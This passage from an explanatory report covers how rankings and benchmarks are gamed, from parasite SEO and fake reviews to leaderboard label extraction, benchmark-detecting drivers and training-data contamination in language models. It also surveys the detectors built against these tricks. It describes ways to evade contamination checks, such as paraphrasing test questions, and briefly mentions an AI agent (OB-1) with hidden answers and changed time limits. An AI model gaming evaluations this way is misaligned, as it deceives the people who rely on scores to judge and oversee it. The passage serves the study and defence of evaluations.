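Bevendorff and colleagues noticed that magazines were the most common newcomers among the sites with the most results. They suspected that a low-quality review section had become a profitable way to support a magazine's main content. Small review sites complained about this too. HouseFresh, which tests air purifiers, said in May 2024 that it had lost 91% of its search traffic while large publishers with less thorough reviews outranked it. Google's automated decisions come without explanations, so HouseFresh could not tell whether it had triggered a penalty or lost traffic in an ordinary ranking change.

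Google's March 2024 policies covered site reputation abuse, which the industry calls parasite SEO (search engine optimisation). A business places its pages on a trusted site so that they rank higher than they would elsewhere. One of Google's examples is a "best casinos" page on a medical website. Google's reviewers issue a manual action against only the offending section of the site.

Publishers then argued that they were closely involved in producing such sections. Google rejected this defence in November 2024 in *Updating our site reputation abuse policy*. It had reviewed licensing deals, part-ownership and other arrangements, and concluded that no amount of involvement by the host changed the nature of the practice. This prevented spammers from evading the policy by paying a host to supervise their pages in name only, but it also put honest partnerships at greater risk.

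Google began enforcing the policy in Europe in January 2025. RTÉ reported that publishers complained of lost revenue. On 13 November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts how very large technology companies treat the businesses that depend on them. The Commission thought the policy affected a "common and legitimate way" for publishers to earn money, according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google's anti-spam policy* (2025). The Current reported that the Commission had seen signs that Google was pushing pages with commercial content so far down that users effectively never saw them. Companies that break the law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide annual turnover.

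Google called the investigation "misguided" in *Defending Search users from "Parasite SEO" spam*. It argued that a payday lender who pays a respected site to host its pages is buying a rank it hasn't earned, which harms honest competitors. It added that a German court had dismissed a similar claim and found the policy valid and consistently applied.

Both arguments have merit because one deal can serve both purposes. A shop may sponsor a newspaper's coupon page to reach the newspaper's readers, to benefit from its rank on Google, or both, and the page would look much the same in each case. Whether the page breaks Google's policy depends on its purpose, which Google's reviewers can only infer.

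In May 2026 Google offered to change its site reputation policy, and the European Commission asked interested parties for comments, according to Business Standard's *Google offers changes to Search spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026). The changes took effect on 30 August. Under Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), manual actions no longer affect results for people searching from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). For these users, Google may instead rank the affected section of a site separately from the rest. Manual actions still apply to searches from elsewhere.

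Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, compares separate ranking to withdrawing a subsidy. Suppose a casino page would score 4 points on its own and gains 6 more from the newspaper that hosts it. Separate ranking leaves the page with 4 points, whereas a demotion can push it below 4. Google made the same change for links in 2016. The change means that a wrong decision by Google harms an honest publisher less, but a spammer also risks less by trying. Google says only that the separation happens "over time", so a page may keep some of the rank it gained from its host for a while.

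Google also revised the criteria that its reviewers use everywhere. Reviewers now consider whether the host had enough input into the section or editorial control over it, which is much closer to what publishers wanted than Google's November 2024 position. They look at the pages' design, quality and stated authorship, and check whether the same text appears on other sites. In Google's examples, a clearly labelled coupon section that the publisher helps to edit is probably acceptable, while an unsigned article about cannabis oil, copied from an online marketplace and hard to reach from the publication's menus, probably isn't.

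Publishers can still file a reconsideration request, and eligible sites can take a dispute to mediation afterwards. A Commission spokesman welcomed the "repeal" of the policy and said the Commission would monitor its replacement (quoted in Outlook Business, *Google Tweaks Search Spam Rules In Europe After EU Antitrust Probe*). Google, however, has kept the policy and describes the change as an adjustment to enforcement. About two months after the change, Google began emailing site owners that their old manual actions no longer counted in Europe (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Email Notifications For Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions No Longer Impact*, 2026). By November 2026, the Commission had not announced a decision to close the case.

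### Yelp's filter

Review sites face a similar problem, since a business can buy favourable reviews for itself or plant bad ones about a rival. Using data on restaurants in Seattle, the economist Michael Luca estimated that one extra star on Yelp raises an independent restaurant's revenue by 5% to 9%.

Yelp uses software to filter out reviews it considers unreliable. The filter devalues these reviews by excluding them from the average rating, but readers can still find them on a separate page.

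In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) studied 316,415 reviews of 3,625 restaurants in the Boston area. Yelp had filtered about 16% of the reviews. That share rose from about 5% of reviews written in 2006 to about 20% by 2013. Filtered reviews were more likely than others to give one star or five.

Restaurants were more likely to have suspicious five-star reviews when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chain restaurants had fewer of them, probably because customers already know what a chain is like. Suspicious one-star reviews became more common when a restaurant faced more competition from independent restaurants serving similar food. This is consistent with some owners posting fake bad reviews of their rivals, though it doesn't show who wrote any particular review.

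Nobody knows how many of the filtered reviews were fake or how many fakes remained in the ratings, so the 16% is not a detection rate. Luca and Zervas treated filtering as an imperfect sign of fraud. They checked this approach against businesses that Yelp's undercover operations had caught trying to buy reviews, and the results supported it. Yelp also penalised businesses caught this way with a 90-day public warning on their pages, which, unlike filtering, can leave a business worse off than if it had never tried to cheat.

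### Bought reviews on Amazon

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, avoided this uncertainty by watching private Facebook groups in which Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. They identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were trying to buy reviews. In a typical deal, the reviewer bought the product and posted a five-star review, and the seller then refunded the price outside Amazon. Amazon's records therefore showed a customer who had paid for and received the product.

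The number of reviews and the average rating both rose soon after recruitment began, but the gains were short-lived. Amazon eventually deleted about half of the reviews for these products. This share is not a detection rate, because the products also had genuine reviews and the researchers could not identify every fake. Amazon took more than 100 days on average to delete a review, long enough for sellers to profit from the higher rating.

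To measure the effect on sales, the researchers used a brief period when Amazon changed its policy and deleted reviews much more aggressively. Sellers who happened to recruit reviewers around that time got much less for their money than those who recruited at other times. The comparison showed that manipulated ratings caused a large increase in sales and that fast deletion can remove much of the benefit.

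After sellers stopped buying fake reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose significantly, especially for new products. Customers had apparently bought products that were worse than their ratings suggested. This is evidence against the more harmless possibility that sellers used fake reviews mainly to draw attention to good new products.

The same researchers and two colleagues then looked for a sign of fraud that would be harder to disguise than a review's wording. Sellers recruit from the same Facebook groups, so products with bought reviews tend to share many reviewers, while most other products share few. *Detecting fake-review buyers using network structure* (2022) showed that these connections could be used to identify products with bought reviews without analysing the text. Sellers could avoid detection by recruiting separate reviewers for every product,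 but that would make each fake review more expensive.

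## Cheating in machine learning contests and hardware benchmarks, 2003 to 2024

ImageNet, an academic contest in image recognition, let each team submit to its test server at most twice a week. The server compared a team's labels with hidden correct ones and returned a score. According to ImageNet (2015), a team at the Chinese search company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. The limit allowed about 48 submissions in that period. The team made more than 40 submissions over five days in March alone.

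The organisers noticed on 14 May, more than five months after the excess submissions began. They told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's, and asked it not to use the server or enter the contest for 12 months. Press reports called this a ban, though the organisers had worded it as a request. The team apologised for what it called a mistake. Baidu then held its own inquiry, found that the team's leader had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit, and dismissed him.

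ImageNet's organisers explained that extra submissions let a team try many slightly different versions of a system and report whichever scores best by chance. The team can also use the test scores to choose which ideas to develop further. AI companies later did something similar on a public leaderboard by privately testing many variants of a model.

### How repeated scores give away the answers

Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a contestant submits 200 sets of random guesses. Each set should get about half the answers right, but luck typically moves a score 1.6 points up or down, so the best of the 200 will probably score about 54%. That set is no better than the others and would score about 50% on new questions.

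A contestant who knows nothing about a test's subject can also work out the answers from the scores. For example, a contestant answers "yes" to all four questions on a yes-or-no test and scores 50%. Changing the first answer to "no" raises the score to 75%, so the first correct answer is "no". Changing the second as well lowers the score to 50%, so the second correct answer is "yes". One more change settles the third question, and the fourth answer then follows from the first score.

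Finding the hidden answers one at a time would take thousands of submissions on a test with thousands of questions, but some scoring rules let a contestant work out several at once. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, studied log-loss, which takes into account how confident each answer is. He worked out the hidden answers from the returned scores alone and got a perfect score in the first stage of a cancer-screening contest. He ranked fourth of 848 contestants without training a model for the task.

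Kaggle, which hosted that contest, limits how often people can submit and rounds the scores it shows them. It also splits the hidden test in two, using one part for the public leaderboard during the contest and the other for the final ranking. A contestant who has learned only the answers to the public part therefore gains nothing in the final ranking, but the public leaderboard can still be badly wrong until then.

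Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, simulated this with 12,000 random yes-or-no labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. They combined random guesses that had happened to score well. The combined entry did much better than chance on the public leaderboard, but got only about half of the other 8,000 labels right. Kaggle's rounding to five decimal places didn't prevent this, because one answer out of 4,000 changes the score by 0.00025.

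### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's solution is to show a contestant a new score only when it is clearly better than the old one. Their method, the Ladder, handles each entry as follows:

1. The organiser calculates the entry's score without showing it.
2. If it beats the contestant's displayed best by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
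3. Otherwise, the leaderboard shows the old best again.

If the margin is 1 point and the displayed best score is 70%, an entry that scores 70.6% doesn't change the display, but one that scores 71.4% raises it to 71%. On a test with 1,000 questions, changing one answer moves the score by 0.1 points, so testing answers one by one usually doesn't change the displayed score. The displayed score can rise at most about 100 times, however many entries a contestant submits, which limits how much the contestant can learn.

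The Ladder's guarantee concerns the gap between the displayed best and the true performance of the contestant's best entry, meaning its expected score on new questions of the same kind. Let k be the number of submissions and n the number of test questions. With a suitable margin, the gap is very likely to stay below a constant multiple of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

On a leaderboard that shows every score, someone trying to exploit it can push the error up to a multiple of √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test questions. On a 4,000-question test, increasing submissions from 100 to 10,000 makes √(k/n) ten times as large but raises the Ladder's bound by only about 11%.

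This protection requires a lot of test data, since halving the Ladder's error bound takes about eight times as many questions. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below a multiple of √(log k / n). This limit is smaller than the Ladder's bound, so a better method may exist. The margin also hides small improvements, even genuine ones. To avoid guessing a good margin, Blum and Hardt offer a version that compares a new entry with the old best question by question and sets the margin from how much their results differ. They admit that this version relies on a statistical test whose assumptions don't strictly hold once contestants react to their scores.

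The simplest form of the Ladder also assumes that each contestant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts, so Baidu's 30 accounts would have required about 30 times as much. Blum and Hardt suggest a more cautious form that runs one copy of the Ladder for each rank instead of each team, so it doesn't matter who owns which account.

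Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The ranking hardly changed, and the few differences near the top were not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest, but it doesn't show that the Ladder prevents gaming, because the original leaderboard was already accurate. Such accuracy seems to be common. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle contests and found little sign that contestants had substantially fitted their entries to the public test. One possible reason, according to Blum and Hardt, is that people who only check whether their latest entry is well ahead of their previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

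### Answers hidden in the winning code

The Ladder doesn't help when contestants can get the answers elsewhere. PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet-adoption site, ran a Kaggle contest to predict from an animal's profile how soon someone would adopt it. But people could already look up what had happened to many of the animals. The winning team, BestPetting, collected these outcomes and hid them in its code as random-looking identifiers, according to DataRobot's *The Problem with Accuracy*.

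The team used only some of the answers to make its score look realistic. A check for impossibly high scores would probably have missed the cheating. Vice's *Kaggle Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that Benjamin Minixhofer, an Austrian teenager who had come sixth, discovered the trick nine months after the contest closed. He had volunteered to help PetFinder.my install the winning systems on its website. In January 2020 Kaggle disqualified the team, which lost first place and the prize.

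Minixhofer needed the code to find the hidden answers, so he could not have found them if the contest had collected only predictions. Even with the code available, nobody found them until someone tried to use the system. Developers have since hidden answers in agent software in much the same way, as OpenBlock did with OB-1.

### Setting a rule that people will try to game

Organisers can also choose a rule that should still work after people have adapted to it. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) use school admissions to illustrate how people adapt. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might want to count books when it selects pupils. But parents who know this can fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

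The model has two players. The Jury publishes a rule f, which gives an applicant 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. The Contestant knows the rule and can change their features from x to y at a cost of c(x, y). The Contestant's payoff is

f(y) − c(x, y)

A person gains 2 by going from rejection to acceptance, so gaming is worthwhile only when it loses them less than 2. The Jury wants to classify as many people as possible correctly according to their original features.

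In the book example, the cost depends only on how many books a family has to add, so the best rule is a single cutoff. If the cutoff is s, measured in the same units as the cost, everyone whose true position is above s − 2 can profitably pass it. The Jury should therefore set the cutoff 2 units above the level it wants.

Suppose that a book costs 0.05 units, so admission is worth the price of 40 books, and that the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books. Sixty families apply. Ten have 50 books each, and there are ten more at each of 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. In each group, five families buy books whenever it pays and five refuse to buy any.

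| Bar | Unqualified families who buy their way in | Qualified families who refuse to buy and are rejected | Qualified families who buy books to get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 books | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 books | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 140 books | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A bar of 140 stops the unqualified families from gaming, because even a family with 90 books would have to buy 50 more. But it rejects ten honest families who have 110 or 130 books, and another ten qualified families have to buy books to get the places they deserve. The school makes ten mistakes at every bar in the table, but as the bar rises, more of them are undeserved rejections and fewer are undeserved admissions.

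If every family bought books whenever the benefit outweighed the cost, as the basic model assumes, the bar of 140 would produce no errors. The right bar therefore depends on how many people game, which the organiser rarely knows. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and allowed for errors in both the estimated costs and the expected amount of gaming. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was only a little gaming. Mixtures of the two classifiers often gave a good compromise between accuracy and resistance to gaming.

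The costs may also differ between applicants. A rich family can buy 30 books more easily than a poor one, so a high bar can favour wealth over merit. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) describes later research on such unequal costs and on the burden that strict rules place on people who qualify. Hardt and colleagues prove that, with more complicated costs, no efficient method can always get very close to the best rule unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a similar result for the easier goal of finding a rule that no small change would improve.

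An organiser can check whether people's claims are true instead of raising the required standard. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add such audits to the model. In their example, a loan applicant can earn a qualification at a cost of 0.6 or invent assets at a cost of 0.2. Getting caught costs the applicant 2, including the lost loan. If the lender detects 5% of false claims, lying has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant lies. At a detection rate of 40%, the expected cost of lying rises to 1.0, so the applicant earns the qualification. The applicant switches at 20%, where both options cost 0.6.

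Rare checks with harsh penalties can therefore deter as well as frequent checks with mild ones. The two policies affect honest people differently, because some checks accuse them wrongly. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that an organisation that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer rare checks and harsh penalties, while someone who counts that harm will prefer frequent checks and mild penalties. Once there are enough checks to deter gaming, more checks only add to the harm.

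### Phones and graphics cards that recognised a test

Hardware makers have gamed benchmarks by writing software that detects the test. In 2003 Futuremark, which made the graphics test 3DMark03, reported that Nvidia's drivers detected parts of the test and took shortcuts. When Futuremark made small changes to the test's code, the drivers no longer detected it, and one card's score fell from 5,806 to 4,679. Futuremark first called the shortcuts cheating, but soon agreed to a joint statement with Nvidia that described them as optimisation for a particular application.

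In 2013, technology journalists found that several Android phones ran their processors faster when a well-known benchmark was open. Futuremark removed some Samsung and HTC models from its rankings that year. Its successor, UL, did the same to several Huawei phones in 2018, after comparing the public version of 3DMark with a private copy that the phones couldn't recognise by name. The phones did run faster during the public test, but owners wouldn't normally get that speed in a game. Huawei then said it would let owners switch on the faster mode themselves.

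### SPEC and the Intel compiler

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit body, publishes benchmarks for processors. Its CPU 2017 tests are real programs supplied as source code, which the tester must translate into processor instructions using a compiler. A better compiler can legitimately make a program faster, but SPEC's rules for CPU 2017 require that any such improvement also work for a wider class of programs than the tests.

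In 2024 SPEC ruled that an Intel compiler had broken this requirement. The compiler used prior knowledge of one test's code and data to speed up that test with an optimization that could help few other programs. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared an affected result with one from a newer processor and a later compiler without this optimization. The newer system was faster on nine of the ten tests but clearly slower on the one Intel had targeted.

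ServeTheHome estimated that the trick had raised overall scores by less than 10%. SPEC's overall score is the geometric mean of the individual test scores, so running one test out of ten 50% faster raises it by about 4% (1.5^(1/10) − 1). Differences this small can still matter when buyers compare similar processors.

TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* reported that more than 2,600 results were affected. SPEC kept them in its database for historical reference, with a note explaining the problem, and refused to publish any more results that used the trick. By the time SPEC acted, Intel had already dropped the trick from a later version of the compiler, and the affected results had been displayed alongside honest ones. SPEC puts each submitted result through a two-week review before publishing it, but its rules state that it has no independent auditor and assumes testers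 are honest.

SPEC's rules for the successor suite, CPU 2026, ban "benchmark specials", meaning techniques tuned too narrowly to its tests. A technique is banned if, for example, it recognises a test by name or relies on information that could only have come from the test. Its maker can defend it by showing that it speeds up at least one independently written, real-world program by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with the technique on and off. If a technique meets the criteria for both the ban and the defence, or for neither, SPEC weighs other evidence, such as whether the technique works on very different programs. This puts much of the burden of proof on the company that benefits, which also knows best how its compiler works.

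Everyone who licenses SPEC's tests agrees to follow its rules, so the rules apply even to results that companies publish on their own. Testers must describe everything that affects performance in enough detail for others to reproduce the result. If a company announces a CPU 2026 score, any SPEC member can demand the raw files, which must be available within 10 working days. Rivals have a reason to look for tricks, and these records help them find any. SPEC can order a new test when a result seems to break the rules, and it has a procedure for penalising misleading public claims.

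AI leaderboards often lack these powers. Many AI benchmarks are free to download, and a company can announce a score without publishing its scaffold or trajectories, or saying how many attempts it made. The leaderboard's organisers can refuse to list the result, but they usually have no agreement that lets them demand its records or make the company withdraw its claim.

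## Test questions in training data, 2020 to 2026

Anyone who can download a benchmark can train a model on it, sometimes without knowing. Language models learn from large collections of web text that contain test questions, often with the answers. OpenAI tried to remove test questions from the data before training GPT-3 in 2020, but a bug in the filter left some in, and the company decided that retraining would cost too much.

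Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't inspect it as Minixhofer inspected the pet-adoption code. Outsiders have instead built detectors that look for signs in a model's behaviour that it was trained on the test questions.

### How the questions get in

Test questions enter training data when people post them on forums, homework sites and code repositories, and the programs that gather web pages copy them. They can also enter through rewording, because developers often use a language model to rephrase existing text so that they have more to train on. Many benchmarks come with practice questions, called the training split, and a separate test split that determines the score. Training on reworded practice questions is common and generally accepted. But if developers reword test questions by mistake, the new text no longer matches the original.

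A developer can also train on the test deliberately, or pay people to write practice material that closely resembles it. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examined the training data of Olmo 3, which its developer publishes, and found material that works much like sample questions from major reasoning benchmarks. Training on this material can raise scores on those benchmarks more than it improves general reasoning. According to the paper's online summary, *soft contamination*, people can independently invent questions equivalent to a test's, so the material doesn't prove that anyone copied the tests.

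As with OB-1's changed time limits, the result alone doesn't show intent. A score could rise by the same ten points whether a web crawler picked up the questions or an engineer copied the file. An investigator would need other evidence, such as staff messages or the code that assembled the training data.

### Matching words and canary strings

Developers can search their own training data for the wording of a test. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) summarises two common rules for doing this. GPT-3's developers counted a question as contaminated if it shared a run of 13 words with the training data. A later rule, which Google used for its PaLM model, requires 70% of the question's eight-word runs to appear in the data.

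Rewording can defeat both rules. A 30-word question contains 23 runs of eight words. Changing one word near the middle breaks eight of them and leaves 15, or 65%, so the question passes the second rule. In 2023 Yang and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters on reworded test questions. It reached scores comparable to those of GPT-4, a far stronger model, and word matching failed to detect the contamination. They proposed searching for passages similar in meaning to a test question and having a language model judge whether each was a rewording of it.

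Word matching also produces false positives. Questions in SQuAD, a reading test, come with paragraphs from Wikipedia, which almost every large training set includes. A match may therefore mean only that the training data contained the paragraph, without the question or its answer. The false positive rate depends on the test and the matching rule.

A canary string is a long random identifier that a benchmark's makers put in its files. Developers can search their training data for it and discard any document that contains it. Outsiders can check whether a finished model can reproduce it, since this requires only the model's output. A model wouldn't produce such a string by chance, but web pages about the benchmark sometimes quote it, so a model that reproduces the string hasn't necessarily seen the questions. Neither check detects a copy of the questions that lacks the string.

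Developers can still disclose what they find when they search their own training data. OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests with a canary string, had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, and it left BIG-bench out of its published results.

### Looking for surprising words

When a model's training data are secret, an auditor can look for signs that it trained on test questions by checking the probabilities it assigns to their text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Text that the model has never seen usually contains a few tokens with very low probabilities. If the model has trained on the text, those probabilities tend to be higher.

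Shi and colleagues based a detector called Min-K% Prob on this difference. It takes the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their logarithms:

Min-K% Prob = (1/E) × Σ log p(token given the tokens before it)

E is the number of tokens selected, and k is usually 20. For a ten-token sentence, the detector uses the two least likely tokens. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.04, the score is about −3.9. If they are 0.2 and 0.3, it is about −1.4. The auditor flags texts that score above a chosen threshold.

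The researchers measured the accuracy of Min-K% Prob by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Min-K% Prob averaged 0.72 on WikiMIA, a set of old and new Wikipedia articles, and reached 0.86 on benchmark questions that the researchers had planted in a Llama model's training data. But that planted collection held only 27 million tokens, and lowering the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the model, made detection much harder. The AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.64 on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions.

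An auditor who wants few false accusations gets much weaker results. According to *Gap-K%* (2026), Min-K% Prob catches between 5% and 26% of the seen texts in WikiMIA at a false positive rate of 5%, depending on the model, the length of the text and whether someone has paraphrased it. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 texts at that rate, 50 of which were in the training data, and the detector catches 20% of those 50. It correctly flags 10 texts and wrongly flags about 48 of the other 950.

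The WikiMIA test itself is also a problem, because its seen articles date from before 2017 and its unseen ones describe events from 2023 onwards. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) compared older Wikipedia text that the model had not trained on with text from after 2023, and the detector still separated the two, so it was responding at least partly to the articles' age. This may also explain why Shi and colleagues found that paraphrasing the articles hardly reduced the detector's accuracy, since a paraphrased article still describes the same event.

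*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Min-K% Prob tends to flag unseen text made up of common words, so a plainly worded test could look contaminated when it isn't. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) compared five similar detectors and found that in most settings they barely did better than guessing. A model with a huge training set is usually trained on each text only a few times, which leaves little trace of it.

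### The order of the questions

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to control the rate of false accusations of contamination. If the questions in a test are in an arbitrary order, a model that has never seen the file should be no more likely to produce that order than any other, whereas a model trained on the file may have memorised the sequence.

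In the basic version, the auditor calculates the probability that the model assigns to the whole file in its published order, then shuffles the questions and calculates it again, many times. The p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

where m is the number of shuffles and b is how many of them the model considers more likely than the published order. With 99 shuffles, of which three beat the published order, p = 4/100 = 0.04. An uncontaminated model would do this well only 4% of the time. But with 99 shuffles p can never fall below 0.01, even if none of them beats the published order, and very small p-values would take an impractical number of shuffles.

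The researchers therefore divided each test into groups of neighbouring questions. For each group, they subtracted the average log probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. Suppose five groups give differences of 2, 4, 3, 1 and 5. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.58, so

t = 3 / (1.58 / √5) ≈ 4.24

With five groups, this t value gives a p-value of about 0.007. An auditor who flags models at p < 0.05 would flag this one, but would also wrongly flag about 5% of uncontaminated models.

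Oren and colleagues tested the method by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten planted test sets. The method missed all three test sets that appeared once, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. For sets that appeared ten times, every p-value was below one in ten billion. In further trials, the method became reliable at about four copies. Missing a single copy may matter less than it seems, since earlier research found that one copy barely changes a model's score.

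The team then checked four public models. Apart from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions that needed separate treatment, the clearest sign of contamination was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on the science test ARC-Easy. The team made 28 comparisons, which raises the chance of a false positive. Dividing the 5% threshold by 28 to allow for this gives about 0.0018, so the result only just passes, and the researchers advised caution.

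The test needs the model's log probabilities, which some companies don't provide, and it detects only copies of the original file. Its guarantee also fails if the order of the questions carries information, for example because they are numbered or similar ones are grouped together. The researchers suspected this problem in at least 14 of MMLU's 57 subjects. Benchmark makers could avoid it by shuffling their questions before release and saying so.

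### Fresh twins of old tests

Researchers can also write a new test that closely matches the old one and compare the scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their version, GSM1k, has 1,000 new problems. According to Scale Labs' *Math*, people wrote the problems without help from language models, and a second group solved each one independently. The team discarded any problem on which the answers disagreed. Scale released only 50 problems, to keep the rest out of training data.

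Several families of models did worse on the new problems, notably Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral. Zhang and colleagues first reported drops of up to 13%, then revised the maximum to 8% in the published paper. The leading GPT and Claude models showed little difference.

Anyone who can get answers from a model can make this comparison. The chance of a false positive depends on the number of questions and how closely the two sets match in difficulty. GSM8k's test split has 1,319 questions. If a model's true ability is 80% on both sets, luck alone will usually produce a gap of up to about 3 points in either direction. A drop of 8 points is hard to explain by chance, but it could come from slightly harder new problems. Zhang and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching the sets on features such as the number of solution steps and how often people solved the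 problems.

A gap also doesn't prove that the test leaked. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k questions tended to have larger gaps, but this accounted for only about a third of the variation. Gaps may also arise because developers trained on similar problems, or chose the version of a model that happened to score best on GSM8k. A leak can also go undetected, because a strong model that has seen the questions may do equally well on new ones. Many of the models with the largest gaps could still solve new problems, though not as well as their GSM8k scores suggested.

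A new test must stay secret to remain useful, but every model that takes it receives the questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) describes a private set of questions that the organisers keep to measure overfitting to their public exam. Other benchmarks have no private set, and OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites contamination as one reason for abandoning that benchmark.

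### Flags on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Zhang and colleagues report that some of the models that did much worse on GSM1k were little-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, ran this leaderboard from 2023 to 2025. Anyone could submit a model with public weights. Hugging Face ran the tests itself, so developers could not easily invent scores, but they could train on the questions, which were public.

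Hugging Face relied largely on its users to find contamination. A user who suspected a model opened a public discussion with the evidence, and the model's developer could reply there. If the complaint held up, Hugging Face flagged the model and linked the flag to the discussion. Readers could hide flagged models from the leaderboard. The flag worked more like Yelp's public warnings than like Kaggle's disqualifications, since the model stayed available for download and its developer could submit another model.

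Contamination could also spread between entries. Hobbyists often made new models by blending the weights of existing ones, so a blend could inherit an inflated score from a contaminated model even if the blend's maker had never seen the test questions. Flagging the original model raised doubts about every blend made from it, though their makers might have done nothing wrong.

In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced the tests on its leaderboard with harder ones, partly because of signs of contamination. One of the replacements was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Users can download it only after agreeing to conditions meant to keep the questions off the web.

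### Marks planted in the test

Two methods from 2025 mark a test before its release so that contamination is easier to prove. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander and colleagues had a language model rewrite the questions while slightly favouring words from a secret list. A model that trains on the rewritten questions picks up some of this preference.

The auditor then checks how often the model predicts words from the list. If the list covers half of the vocabulary, an uncontaminated model should choose from it about 5,000 times in 10,000 independent predictions. A count of 5,150 is three standard deviations higher, which gives a p-value of about 0.001. Sander and colleagues got a p-value of that size for a small model after contamination had raised its ARC-Easy score by 5 points. The auditor needs the secret list and the model's word-by-word predictions.

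DyePack, by Cheng and colleagues, uses only a model's answers to detect whether it was trained on a test. The test's makers add groups of items that share an unusual pattern and give each group a random answer unrelated to its questions. A model trained on the test tends to learn these answers, while other models match them only by chance.

With ten possible answers and eight patterns, the chance that an uncontaminated model matches at least seven is

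8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸ = 0.00000073

Cheng and colleagues report that DyePack's false positive rate on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, is less than one in a million, and that it caught every contaminated model in their experiments. This is a much stronger guarantee against false accusations than Min-K% Prob offers. But the researchers had contaminated those models themselves, and DyePack cannot help with tests already in circulation, such as GSM8k.

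### How detectors compare in 2026

Most detectors were first shown to work on models with simple training and with large amounts of text to compare. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three of them in more realistic conditions, on 25 models and with sets of text about as small as a benchmark. Only 201 of the 335 results (60%) were correct.

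LLM Dataset Inference combines many weak signals like the one from Min-K% Prob to check whether the suspect questions look more familiar to the model than similar questions it has definitely not seen. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates artificial text for that comparison when no unseen questions are available. CoDeC puts another item from the same dataset in front of each question. The extra item usually helps a model predict a question from an unfamiliar dataset, but it can hinder a model that has memorised the material, so CoDeC flags a dataset if the extra item lowers the model's confidence on more than 80% of questions.

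In one experiment, Zarzecki and colleagues used four sizes of Pythia, a family of models with public training data. For each size, they tested four kinds of text from the model's training data and four matching sets from outside it.

| Method | Correct results (of 32) | Contamination missed (of 16) | False positives (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 | 16 | 4 |
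| CoDeC | 16 | 0 | 16 |

CoDeC flagged everything, so it was right exactly half the time. It may still show that a model was trained on similar material, but it can't show which part of a benchmark was in the training data, which is the important question when one part is for practice and another for scoring. LLM Dataset Inference did well here because the unseen sets closely matched the seen ones. In tests on OLMo 2, which was trained in several stages, it flagged ordinary differences between practice and test questions as contamination. It also flags a dataset when p is below 0.1, so even under ideal conditions it would wrongly flag about one uncontaminated model in ten.

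Good comparison text doesn't help if the model has retained too little of what it was trained on. In one trial, *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) further trained a small Pythia model on 700 SQuAD items and held back another 700 for comparison. The AUC for telling the two sets apart was 0.544, only slightly better than guessing.

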